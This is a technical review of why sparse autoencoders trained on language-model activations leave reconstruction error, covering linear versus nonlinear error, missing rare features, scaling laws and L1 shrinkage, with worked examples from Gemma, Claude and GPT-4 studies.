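In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as SAE width increased at a fixed L0. The total error shrank, so nearly all the improvement came from the linear part. In a breakdown by token, linear error also fell as the SAE widened, while nonlinear error mostly stayed the same.

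If this continued indefinitely, the total FVU could never fall below the nonlinear FVU, however wide the SAE became. Shi and colleagues give the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the total for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at an L0 of about 60:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317)

The curve gives an FVU of about 0.31 for 16,384 latents, 0.25 for 131,072 and 0.22 for about 1 million. Its limit for an infinitely wide SAE is 0.186, and the gap above that limit halves with each roughly ninefold increase in width. At 16,384 latents, the linear and nonlinear parts of the error are about equal, so the nonlinear FVU is somewhere near 0.16. On these rough figures, an infinitely wide SAE would still have linear error of about 3% of the variance, on top of the nonlinear error.

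That estimate relies on extrapolating two curves beyond any measured width. The floor also depends on sparsity, since nonlinear FVU fell when L0 increased. At some other layers, nonlinear FVU also fell slightly as width increased, although Gemma Scope has few SAEs to compare at those layers. The evidence supports a floor for some middle layers at a fixed L0, within the range of widths tested.

### Small SAEs predict the errors of large ones

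The third regression asks whether the tokens that are difficult for a small SAE are also difficult for a large one:

‖e_large‖² ≈ c‖e_small‖²

The regression fits only one number, c, and a constant, so it cannot learn anything about particular kinds of text. It still predicted the errors of larger SAEs well for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, though less well when the two SAEs differed more in width. Adding the size of the small SAE's nonlinear error as a second predictor reduced the unexplained variance by up to 5%, as would be expected if nonlinear error is the part that persists as SAEs grow.

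Researchers can use this result to predict which tokens a large SAE will reconstruct poorly before they train it. The result is also evidence against the idea that errors on particular tokens are accidents of one training run. It does not favour any one of the remaining explanations, because very rare features, dense components and a weak encoder could each make the same tokens hard to reconstruct at every width.

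### The accounting equation

Engels and colleagues explain the three results with a model of what an activation contains. It follows the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis:

x = (f₁w₁ + … + fₙwₙ) + Dense(x)

Dense(x) could be noise, nonlinear features or anything else that does not fit into a few directions. An SAE with m latents, by assumption, learns the m most common features but gets their strengths and directions slightly wrong. Its output is then

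x̂ = f̂₁ŵ₁ + … + f̂ₘŵₘ

where the hats mark the SAE's imperfect versions. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

e = Dense(x) + [(f₁w₁ − f̂₁ŵ₁) + … + (fₘwₘ − f̂ₘŵₘ)] + [fₘ₊₁wₘ₊₁ + … + fₙwₙ]

The first bracket is the introduced error, which comes from features that the SAE has learned imperfectly. The second bracket contains the absent features. In words:

error = dense component + introduced error + absent features

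As algebra this is always true, because Dense(x) can absorb whatever the features do not cover. The model makes predictions only once it also assumes how each term behaves:

| Term | Can a linear map predict it? | As the SAE widens |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Yes, if they lie in different directions from the learned features | Shrinks |
| Dense component | Yes, on the same condition | Stays about the same |
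| Introduced error | No | Stays about the same |

Under these assumptions, the vector regression separates introduced error from absent features and the dense component. If those two occupy directions of their own, the nonlinear error equals the introduced error. If they share directions with the learned features, the regression can't fully predict them, and the nonlinear error is only an upper limit on the introduced error. Widening the SAE then separates the two within the linear error, because it removes the error from absent features but leaves the dense component. The 3% of variance left over in the extrapolation would be the dense component.

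The size regression is meant to detect absent features, since a sum of sparse, nearly perpendicular directions has a predictable length. As the SAE widens and absent features make up less of the error, the size should become harder to predict, and it does. The regression between SAEs is also consistent with this explanation, because a large SAE's error would consist mostly of the two terms that do not shrink.

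The weakest assumption is that none of the introduced error is linear. Engels and colleagues defend it by noting that an SAE is a nonlinear function, but they acknowledge that if the assumption is wrong, they will underestimate the introduced error and overestimate the dense component.

### Testing the method on planted errors

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma 2, so Engels and colleagues tested their method on artificial activations whose contents they did know:

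1. They took the outputs of a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and treated them as if they were activations. These are sums of known directions with realistic strengths.
2. They passed them through the same SAE again, with some latents switched off to imitate absent features.
3. They added Gaussian noise to the artificial activations to imitate a dense component, and to the SAE's new outputs to imitate introduced error.
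4. They estimated both quantities with the regressions and compared the estimates with the amount of noise they had planted.

| Planted noise | Correlation with estimated dense component | Correlation with estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| In the activations | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| In the SAE's outputs | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Each estimate tracked the kind of noise it was meant to track. But random noise added to an output is independent of the activation, so no linear map of the activation could predict it. The test therefore relies on the assumption that introduced error is nonlinear and cannot check it. Real introduced error depends on the activation, and some of that dependence may well be linear.

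In a second test, Engels and colleagues built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and imitated an SAE by leaving out some of the directions. They added no noise, so the only error came from the missing features, and the nonlinear error should have been zero or at least constant. Instead, the variance explained by the output and the linear map together followed a parabola, with its lowest point when they had removed an intermediate number of directions.

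A short calculation accounts for the shape. Suppose that absent features contribute a share q of the variance, that features are independent, and that absent and learned features are both spread evenly over all dimensions. A linear map then has no way of telling them apart. The best it can do is to attribute a share q of every activation to absent features, which leaves

nonlinear FVU = q(1 − q)

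This is zero when nothing is missing and also when everything is, because in the second case the error is the activation itself. In between it rises to 0.25, even though all the error comes from ordinary linear features. The smallest case is the one from the first section, where two features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. If an SAE has learned f₁ perfectly and lacks f₂, a linear map from h predicts only half of the variance that f₂ contributes, and the other half counts as nonlinear error.

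Engels and colleagues suggest that random vectors are a poor imitation of language model activations, which agrees with Giglemiani and colleagues' findings on activation plateaus. The measurements that Engels and colleagues made on Gemma also differ from the evenly spread case. At an FVU of 0.31, the formula implies that a linear map should predict about 31% of the error, but the map predicted roughly half. The real error must therefore lie partly in directions of its own. The formula also implies that nonlinear FVU should fall by about a fifth between 16,384 and 1 million latents, rather than staying constant. Interference between features can thus account for some of the nonlinear error, but probably not for error that remains however many latents are added.

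### Do the two parts differ in kind?

If linear error contains features missing from the SAE and nonlinear error mostly does not, a new SAE should learn more from the linear part. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using about 100 million tokens. They chose an SAE whose two error parts were about equal in size, so that a size difference would not make either part easier to learn. The new SAE trained on linear error reached a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of about 0.54, and the one trained on nonlinear error reached about 0.59.

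Llama 3.1 70B then wrote an explanation of each latent from example texts and used it to predict where else the latent would activate. For 1,000 random latents from each SAE, the predictions were about 5 percentage points more accurate for linear error than for nonlinear error. Across 329 SAEs, the size of the linear error was also easier to predict from the activation than the size of the nonlinear error.

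All three differences are in the direction the model predicts, but the first two are small. The nonlinear error has some structure, since an SAE explains 41% of its variance with latents almost as easy to interpret as the others. The linear part's advantage may also have a simpler cause. If the linear map mainly uses a limited set of directions, its output varies in fewer dimensions and is easier to compress, whatever it contains.

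Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the SAE output. In both cases, the cross-entropy loss recovered in proportion to the size of the part they restored, though the linear part may have helped slightly more. Both parts therefore help explain why SAE outputs disturb the language model. The verb experiments in the previous section replaced the whole error at once, so they cannot show which part carried the information about singular and plural.

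A better encoder hardly changed nonlinear error, even though it reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5%. SAEs at earlier points in the model were more informative. Using the outputs of SAEs for the previous layer's activation and for the attention and MLP sublayers, Engels and colleagues could predict 4 to 14% of the variance in nonlinear error at layer 20 and 6 to 10% of the variance in total error. This could help circuit research by letting researchers trace a little of each error node back to latents they can interpret.

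The output of the layer-20 SAE itself predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this figure is misleading. Rearranging the definitions gives

x̂ = x − linear error − nonlinear error

The SAE's output therefore contains the nonlinear error with its sign reversed, and a regression on that output can recover part of the error without modeling what causes it.

### Linear error without absent features

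An SAE can have linear error even when its dictionary has a latent for every feature. In the four-token example, both features have a latent and there is no dense component, so all of the error is introduced error, caused by the limit of one active latent. A linear map still predicts two thirds of the error's variance. Under the accounting model, that two thirds would wrongly count as absent features or dense component.

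Shrinkage is an even simpler case. If an SAE found every feature in an activation x but returned 0.9x, its error would be 0.1x, which is an exact linear function of x. The maps for the Gemma Scope SAEs captured more than shrinkage, since their predictions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, and pure shrinkage would give 1.

Nor does linear error require the activation to contain sparse features at all. Take Gaussian noise with different variances in different directions and keep only the directions with the most variance. This is a projection, which multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix P:

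x̂ = Px

e = x − Px = (I − P)x

In this example, the error is an exact linear function of the activation, with an R² of 1, even though the data contain nothing for a dictionary to learn. A high R² for the error vector shows that the SAE reconstructs some directions worse than others, but not whether those directions hold thousands of rare features or a few dense ones.

If the noise is symmetric around zero, x and −x are equally likely and have errors of the same length, so no linear probe can predict the error's size. In real SAEs, linear probes predict it with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95, which rules out an error made up only of symmetric noise. The error could still come from dense components that vary with the kind of text, because the kind of text may be predictable from the activation.

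Layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one of the layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, shows some evidence of such components. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues trained SAEs on this layer alongside a linear channel limited to 24 dimensions. The channel took over a compact part of the activation that matters to the model's predictions, and the number of latents that are active on most tokens fell by up to 84%. A small dense channel therefore seems to capture at least some of this layer's linear structure better than a longer list of sparse features does.

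### Later replications

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole set of regressions on a language model from 2025 or 2026. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) repeated the regressions for the error's size and the error vector, along with the nonlinear FVU measurement, on Gemma 2 9B. It compared Gemma Scope with SAEs trained only on medical text. The medical SAEs' errors were less predictable in both size and direction, and their nonlinear FVU was higher.

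O'Neill and colleagues conclude that their SAEs had captured most of the linear structure and left a smaller, more purely nonlinear remainder. The lower R² fits this, although R² also falls in the evenly spread case whenever an SAE explains more of the variance. The higher nonlinear FVU is harder to reconcile with a smaller remainder, because it means that nonlinear error was a larger share of the activation's variance. Learning absent features should have left that share unchanged or reduced it. The medical SAEs may have had more introduced error, or medical activations may vary less, which would raise the ratio.

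Results from another method give some support to the finding that the same tokens are difficult for different SAEs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) compared SAEs with Lorsa, which breaks an attention layer into many sparsely active parts, on about 10,000 tokens in three layers of Pythia-160M. The two methods tended to have large errors on the same tokens. The paper suggests very rare features, nonlinear components or dense components as possible reasons. However, it measured agreement with cosine similarity, which can be high even when the error sizes are unrelated, because they are never negative. For example, two unrelated sets of error sizes with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 would have a cosine similarity of about 0.92.

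## Is the dictionary missing rare features?

Large dictionaries lack latents for many things the language model has learned, most of them rare. These missing features probably cause some of the reconstruction error, but it is unclear how much. OpenAI's scaling laws for GPT-4 SAEs include error that extra latents would not remove. In an experiment with artificial features, one SAE left 29% of the variance unexplained even though the features it had found made up about 99% of all feature occurrences.

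### Why common features come first

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) treat SAE training as dividing a fixed number of latents among features. In their simplest case, feature i is present at strength 1 on a fraction pᵢ of tokens and absent from the rest. They assume that each latent responds to only one feature and that all feature directions are perpendicular to each other, so the loss on a token is the sum of the losses on its features.

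A feature without a latent adds a squared error of 1 whenever it occurs. A feature with a latent adds no error, but its latent costs the sparsity penalty λ. The average loss per token is therefore

L = λ × (sum of pᵢ over features with a latent) + (sum of pᵢ over features without one)

Giving feature i a latent lowers the loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), and a second latent for the same feature doesn't lower it further. If λ is below 1, the best use of N latents is to cover the N most common features.

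Suppose that ten features occur on 100, 50, 33, 25, 20, 17, 14, 12, 11 and 10 of every 1,000 tokens, that the SAE has four latents, and that λ is 0.1. Without any latents, the total squared error over 1,000 tokens is 292. Latents for the four most common features remove 208 of this and leave 84. The penalty adds 20.8, for a total loss of 104.8. Replacing the latent for the fourth feature with one for the tenth would raise the loss to 118.3. So the best SAE removes 71% of the squared error but has no latents for the six rarest features, and its reconstructions omit them completely.

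If features differ in strength and the sparsity penalty is λ per active latent, then adding a latent for a feature with strength sᵢ that is active with probability pᵢ lowers the expected loss by pᵢ(sᵢ² − λ). A strong rare feature can therefore get a latent before a weak common one. A feature with sᵢ² below λ never gets a latent, however common it is, because adding one would raise the loss.

The same model predicts how the error falls as the dictionary widens. If frequencies follow a power law, pᵢ = C/i^(1+α) with α above zero, the squared error left after N latents is

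Σ pᵢ over i > N ≈ (C/α) N^(−α)

With α = 0.5, halving this error takes four times as many latents. The error approaches zero as the number of latents grows, so any constant term in a measured scaling law needs another explanation.

Real SAEs fit this picture only loosely. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents in two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they activate, and found that frequency falls between ranks 100 and 10,000 as a power law with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57. They take this to mean an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, but the exponent in their formula is −(1 + α), which would make α negative. If feature frequencies kept falling this slowly forever, every token would have infinitely many active features. Either the frequencies fall faster further down the ranking, or latents do not match features one to one. The second is likely in any case, since real features overlap, one latent can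 absorb part of what another represents, and a curved feature can occupy many latents.

### Missing concepts in Claude's dictionaries

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. All three explained at least 65% of the variance. The researchers also compared how often a concept occurs in text with whether each dictionary had a latent for it.

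Common concepts were more likely to have a latent, and larger dictionaries included latents for rarer concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives a rule of thumb that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The allocation model implies the same rule if concept frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the Nth most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/N.

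Even the largest dictionary, an SAE with 34 million latents, had obvious gaps. O'Neill and colleagues recount that Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah used a similar example to estimate how many features are missing. An SAE with 13 million features had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also has information about individual coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found. Olah called the missing features "dark matter" and suggested that features below some frequency may be practically impossible to find without far more efficient methods.

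This estimate assumes that everything the model can discuss has its own direction. The model might instead represent a coffee shop through common features for coffee, San Francisco and the words in the shop's name, and then the SAE would need no extra latent. There is good evidence that dictionaries lack latents for rare concepts, but it comes from counting concepts and does not measure reconstruction error. A more direct test would compare the error on text about boroughs that have a latent with the error on similar text about boroughs that don't.

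### Would an infinitely wide dictionary still have errors?

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of TopK SAEs for GPT-4 with n latents, K of them active on each token:

FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln K − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln K ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln K)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens. The second does not depend on n, so it would remain in an infinitely wide SAE. The coefficients give these values:

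| Active latents (K) | First term, 131,072 latents | First term, 16.8 million latents | Constant term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

At 16.8 million latents, the constant makes up two thirds of the error for K = 32 and about three quarters for K = 128. Halving the first term from there would take about 70 times as many latents for K = 32 and 23 times as many for K = 128.

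Gao and colleagues had not expected a constant, but including one made the formula fit much better. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that an SAE can hardly compress. The constant falls slightly as K rises. In the allocation model, the number of active latents makes no difference once there are enough to cover all the features on a token, so the limit on active latents probably contributes to the constant.

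The constant could still include error from features missing from the dictionary. If a model has billions of features much rarer than any an SAE has learned, going from 100,000 latents to 16 million would leave nearly all of them missing. The error from these features would look constant over the measured range. For K = 60, the formula gives a constant of 0.19, close to the limit of 0.186 that Engels and colleagues fitted for Gemma 2 9B at a similar L0. The two groups scaled the activations differently, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

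With K fixed, larger language models also needed wider SAEs to reach the same error, and their errors fell more slowly as the SAEs widened. This could be because larger models have more rare features, but it could also be because they have more active features per token.

### Can an SAE miss features when it has enough latents?

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and added up about 20 of them, with varying strengths, to make each activation. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

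When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (the last of which train nested dictionaries of different sizes) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, while the TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. The paper attributes the difference to TopK's hard limit on the number of active latents per token, which makes it harder to reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions. Since the features were equally common, rarity cannot explain these failures, and neither can a shortage of latents.

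In a more realistic version, features appeared in anywhere from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 300,000. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

Based on their frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. If the 43% that the TopK SAE recovered were exactly the most common ones, the features it missed contributed very little variance, yet it failed to explain 29% of the variance. So even though it lacked most of the features, most of its error must have come from features it had found, through inexact directions or wrong strengths.

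Twenty active features in 100 dimensions is more crowded than the usual SAE setup for language models. The same paper's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, for example, use 80 to 320 active latents in 2,304 dimensions. The artificial features also occur independently, unlike real ones. The exact percentages probably don't carry over to language models.

The partly random SAEs mentioned earlier, which the paper trained on real activations, came in three versions:

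- Random decoder: the latents' directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder trains as usual.
- Nearly random decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- Random encoder: the encoder's weights stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The scores below are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The concept test measures how accurately a single latent detects a topic or sentiment; guessing would score 0.5. The editing test measures whether changing latents alters one fact, such as a city's country, without affecting others.

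| SAE | Variance explained | Concept test | Editing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The directions in the nearly random decoder can still partly align with real features. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, and its encoder can freely learn to detect that feature. The fully random versions explain much less variance, but an SAE can still explain more than half of the variance with directions it never learned. A fall in FVU therefore does not by itself show that an SAE has found more of the model's features.

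### Widening the dictionary

The most obvious test is to add latents while keeping L0 fixed. If the dictionary is missing rare features, the new latents should activate on rarer concepts than the old ones, and error should decrease mainly on the tokens where they activate. An overall reduction in error is weaker evidence, because even random directions approximate activations better when there are more of them to choose from. If the error on a rare concept does not change, the SAE may not be using its new latents, or the error may have a different cause.

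Wider SAEs do not always perform better. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Qwen3-1.7B at the same L0 values. For attention outputs, the wider SAEs preserved the model's predictions less consistently across layers, and at one early layer they explained an unusually low share of the variance. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra latents split stable features into less consistent pieces, though they did not test this.

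### Training a second SAE on the error

If the error consists of missing features, a second SAE trained on it should find latents for recognisable concepts that the first SAE lacks. Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error and found fairly interpretable latents in both.

Interpretable latents in a second SAE trained on the error are not enough to show that the dictionary is missing features. If the error came purely from shrinkage, the second SAE would still learn interpretable latents, but they would duplicate the first dictionary. Latents are evidence of missing features only if their directions are new and they activate on concepts that no existing latent covers. If they mostly repeat old directions, the error comes from existing latents activating at the wrong strengths. If the second SAE reconstructs the error no better than it would reconstruct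 noise with the same covariance, the error probably contains few sparse features of any kind.

Gao and colleagues built a version of this idea into training by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the current error. The dead latents can then learn to represent what the live ones have missed.

### Training on a single subject

Medical features appear far more often in medical text than in general text. If SAEs learn the most frequent features first, an SAE trained only on medical text should learn many medical features that a general SAE of the same width leaves out. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. At the same width and L0, their SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's and preserved more of the language model's performance.

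As expected, the medical SAEs also had more specialized latents, such as those for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the inner ear. On the same text, a Gemma Scope SAE's latents included ones for the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of the verb "get".

This is some of the best evidence that missing features matter, because the language model and the number of latents stayed the same. However, the questions share both a subject and a standard format, and an SAE can reduce its error by learning the format. A useful control would be an SAE trained on equally uniform questions about another subject. If it did as well on the medical questions, the improvement would come from the format.

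### Measuring errors on unfamiliar text

If an SAE lacks features for a new kind of text, its error should rise on that text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley et al., 2026) trained a small language model and its SAEs on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then added typos. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more latents were active over a passage at layer 6.

They also combined the reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly rarely used latents activate. With typos in half the words, the average combined score rose about 8%, from 527.9 to 568.7, but this does not show how much of the rise came from the error. The SAEs used an L1 penalty, so they could respond to strange text by activating more latents. A TopK SAE can't do that, so its error would probably rise more.

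The language model's training data in this experiment contained no typos either. Suresh and colleagues wanted to detect input that is unfamiliar to the model, and the test works for that purpose. But the extra error may come from the model's own difficulty with typos, and the model may have no typo feature for the SAE to miss.

Finding features that the language model has but the SAE lacks requires text that is familiar to the model and new to the SAE. Anders and Bloom give one example: SAE errors rise at positions beyond the context length used to train the SAE, although GPT-2 handles those positions normally. O'Neill and colleagues cite another example from Kissane and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on ordinary web text lacked features for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chat data had them.

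### Too few latents or too little training data?

A feature can be missing from the dictionary because all the latents represent more common features, or because the training data contained too few examples for the SAE to learn it. A feature with frequency pᵢ occurs about pᵢT times in T training tokens. If an SAE needs m examples to learn a feature, it cannot learn any feature with a frequency below m/T, however many latents it has. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE trained on 40 billion tokens, so a feature that occurs once per billion tokens would appear about 40 times.

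Wider dictionaries need more data. If the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), giving the Nth feature a fixed number of examples requires training data proportional to N^(1+α). But Gao and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-4 stopped improving after a number of tokens proportional to only about N^0.65, where N is the number of latents. They point out that this trend cannot continue, because the number of training examples per latent would approach zero. Templeton and colleagues likewise found that the best use of a larger computing budget was to increase the number of latents somewhat faster than the number of training steps.

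Dead latents suggest that width was not the only limit on Claude's dictionaries. About 2% of latents were dead in the 1-million-latent SAE, 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one. The largest SAE was therefore 8.5 times as wide as the 4-million one but had only about 4.6 times as many live latents. Some of the dead latents may have represented very rare features, however. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not activate in a sample of 10 million tokens, and a feature that occurs independently at an average rate of once per 100 million tokens would be missing from about 90% of such samples.

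Training on one subject cannot separate the two causes, because it makes the subject's features both more common than their competitors and more frequent in the data. Suppose a disease accounts for one in 100,000 tokens of medical text, and medical text makes up 1% of a general collection. In 49 million tokens, the disease occurs about 490 times in the medical text but only about 5 times in the general collection. Changing the width and the amount of data separately is more informative:

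| Change | If latents are too few | If data is too scarce | If the feature is not absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| More latents, same data | Error on the rare concept falls | New latents die or split common features | Little change |
| More data of the same kind, same latents | Little change | Error falls | Little change |
| More examples of the concept, same latents | Error falls, but rises for concepts that lose their latents | Error falls | Little change |

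The first two rows apply when the SAE is short of either latents or data, but not both. If it is short of both, adding more of one won't reduce the error much unless it also gets more of the other.

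## Does the sparsity penalty shrink the features that are found?

An L1 penalty makes every active latent too weak, which researchers call shrinkage or feature suppression. A feature can therefore add to the error even when it has its own latent. In language models, correcting the strengths of an L1 SAE's latents removes only part of its error. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have no L1 penalty and largely avoid shrinkage, but they still have large errors.

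### What an L1 penalty does to one latent

Suppose an activation contains a single feature of strength a, and the SAE has a latent with exactly the right direction, of length 1. If the latent's strength is f, the squared error is (a − f)² and the penalty is λf. Training therefore minimizes

(a − f)² + λf, with f at least 0

The slope of this expression is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at f = a − λ/2. If that value is negative, the best choice is f = 0, so

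f = max(0, a − λ/2)

With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 2 is reconstructed at 1.8. The reduction adds 0.04 to the squared error but lowers the penalty by 0.08. A feature of strength 0.5 is reconstructed at 0.3, and one of strength 0.15 disappears even though the dictionary has a latent for it. The penalty reduces every latent that stays active by the same 0.2, so weaker features shrink proportionally more, by 40% at a strength of 0.5 compared with 10% at a strength of 2. A feature's frequency doesn't affect the shrinkage, because the squared error and the penalty both arise only on tokens where the feature is present.

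The direction's length has to stay fixed for this to work. Otherwise the SAE could halve f and double the length of the direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the output.

If k latents with perpendicular directions are active, each leaves an error of λ/2 along its own direction:

e = (λ/2)(w₁ + … + wₖ)

‖e‖² = kλ²/4

With λ = 0.4 and 50 active latents, the squared error is 2. That is 1% of the activation's squared length if every feature has a strength of 2, but 16% if every strength is 0.5.

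Shrinkage also changes the direction of the output when features differ in strength. For example, reducing strengths of 2 and 0.5 by 0.2 each gives 1.8 and 0.3, which turns the output about 5° towards the stronger feature. In the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, changing only an activation's length had almost no effect on the predictions. This suggests that uniform shrinkage would do little harm, but an L1 penalty shrinks weak features by a larger proportion than strong ones.

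### Correcting the strengths after training

Wright and Sharkey (2024) gave the one-latent derivation in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* and looked for the effect in Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 entries. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on each of the model's six layers. Their loss divides the squared error by the number of entries, so a penalty weight of c should reduce each active latent by 512c/2, or about 0.51 for their c of 0.002.

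They then gave each latent a scaling factor and trained these factors and the decoder without the penalty. The encoder stayed frozen, so the same latents remained active. When they let the encoder train as well, many more latents became active.

| Layer | Output length / activation length, before | After | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 5% |
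| 3 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 10% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12% |

On average, this removed 9% of the squared error and 24% of the increase in perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss). Training only the scaling factors removed 6% and 16%, respectively. The sixth layer improved as much as any other even though its outputs were barely too short before, so some of the benefit probably came from better decoder directions.

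The fine-tuning raised weak latents proportionally more than strong ones, as the derivation predicts. It also raised frequent latents more than rare ones. At layer 5, the correlation between a latent's scaling and the logarithm of its frequency was 0.79, and 0.65 after controlling for strength. The derivation does not predict this frequency effect, and Wright and Sharkey did not explain it. It may come from interactions between latents, which the derivation ignores.

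### Separating the choice of latents from their strength

A ReLU encoder uses the same number to determine whether a latent is active and how strong it is. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate why this is a problem in their JumpReLU paper. If interference from other features gives a latent readings of up to 0.3 when its feature is absent, and the feature has a strength of 1 when present, a ReLU encoder has to subtract 0.3 from every reading to remove the false ones. This reduces the true strength to 0.7. A JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of 0.3 removes the false readings and leaves the true strength at 1.

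JumpReLU training also adds a fixed penalty λ for each active latent, as in the earlier model of how an SAE allocates its latents. The SAE should therefore drop a latent if a² is below λ and otherwise keep it at full strength. In a TopK SAE, only the reconstruction error influences the strengths of the K latents it keeps. *AbsTopK* (2025) proves that ReLU corresponds to an L1 penalty, while JumpReLU and TopK correspond to a penalty on the number of active latents.

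| True strength | L1 penalty, λ = 0.4 | Price per active latent, λ = 0.4 | TopK, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total squared error | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The fixed penalty gives the largest error here because it keeps only one latent. TopK and the L1 penalty both keep the same two latents, but TopK's error is about a fifth as large.

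An earlier design, the Gated SAE, splits the encoder in two (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*). A gate determines which latents are active, and a separate calculation with its own scale and offset sets their strengths. The L1 penalty remains but applies only to the gate. An extra loss term also trains the gate's values to reconstruct the activation, but it uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it cannot distort the dictionary.

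They measured shrinkage with a quantity called the relative reconstruction bias:

γ = mean of ‖x̂‖² / mean of x̂·x

γ is the number by which every SAE output should be divided to minimize the squared error. If γ is below 1, the outputs are too small overall. Gated SAEs had a γ of about 1 on a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B. Ordinary L1 SAEs had a γ below 1, and it fell further as the penalty increased. At many of the tested sites, Gated SAEs needed half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs to recover the same share of the language model's loss.

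On the one-layer model, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of a trained L1 SAE, then trained a new scale and offset for each latent's strength. This eliminated the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE, so most of the Gated SAE's improvement must come from better directions. The L1 penalty may still have caused the L1 SAE's worse directions, since it influences the whole SAE during training, but rescaling the latents can't fix them.

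### Testing for shrinkage

Gao and colleagues tested this more directly. For each activation, they kept the SAE's decoder and its choice of active latents fixed, then searched for the non-negative latent strengths that gave the smallest squared error. The strengths rose on average in ReLU SAEs, but in TopK SAEs they changed less and showed no tendency to rise. Refitting improved the reconstructions of both types but closed only part of the gap between them, so the ReLU SAEs must also have had worse decoder directions or chosen worse latents.

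In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated the test on a small artificial network that stores 22 features in 8 dimensions. With about four latents active at a time, refitting raised the strengths in an L1 SAE by 22.5% and removed 91% of its squared error. In a TopK SAE, refitting changed the average strength by only 0.05% but still removed 65% of the squared error, so some strengths must have been too high and others too low. A large improvement from refitting is evidence of shrinkage only if the strengths also rise consistently. The percentages probably don't apply to language models, because adjusting four strengths in 8 dimensions can remove far more of the error than adjusting 50 in several thousand.

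Refitting can also raise a latent's strength without the penalty having shrunk it. If a missing feature partly overlaps with an active latent, refitting will strengthen the latent to cover some of that feature. Missing features in random directions would lower about as many strengths as they raise, but real ones may overlap with active latents more often than they would by chance.

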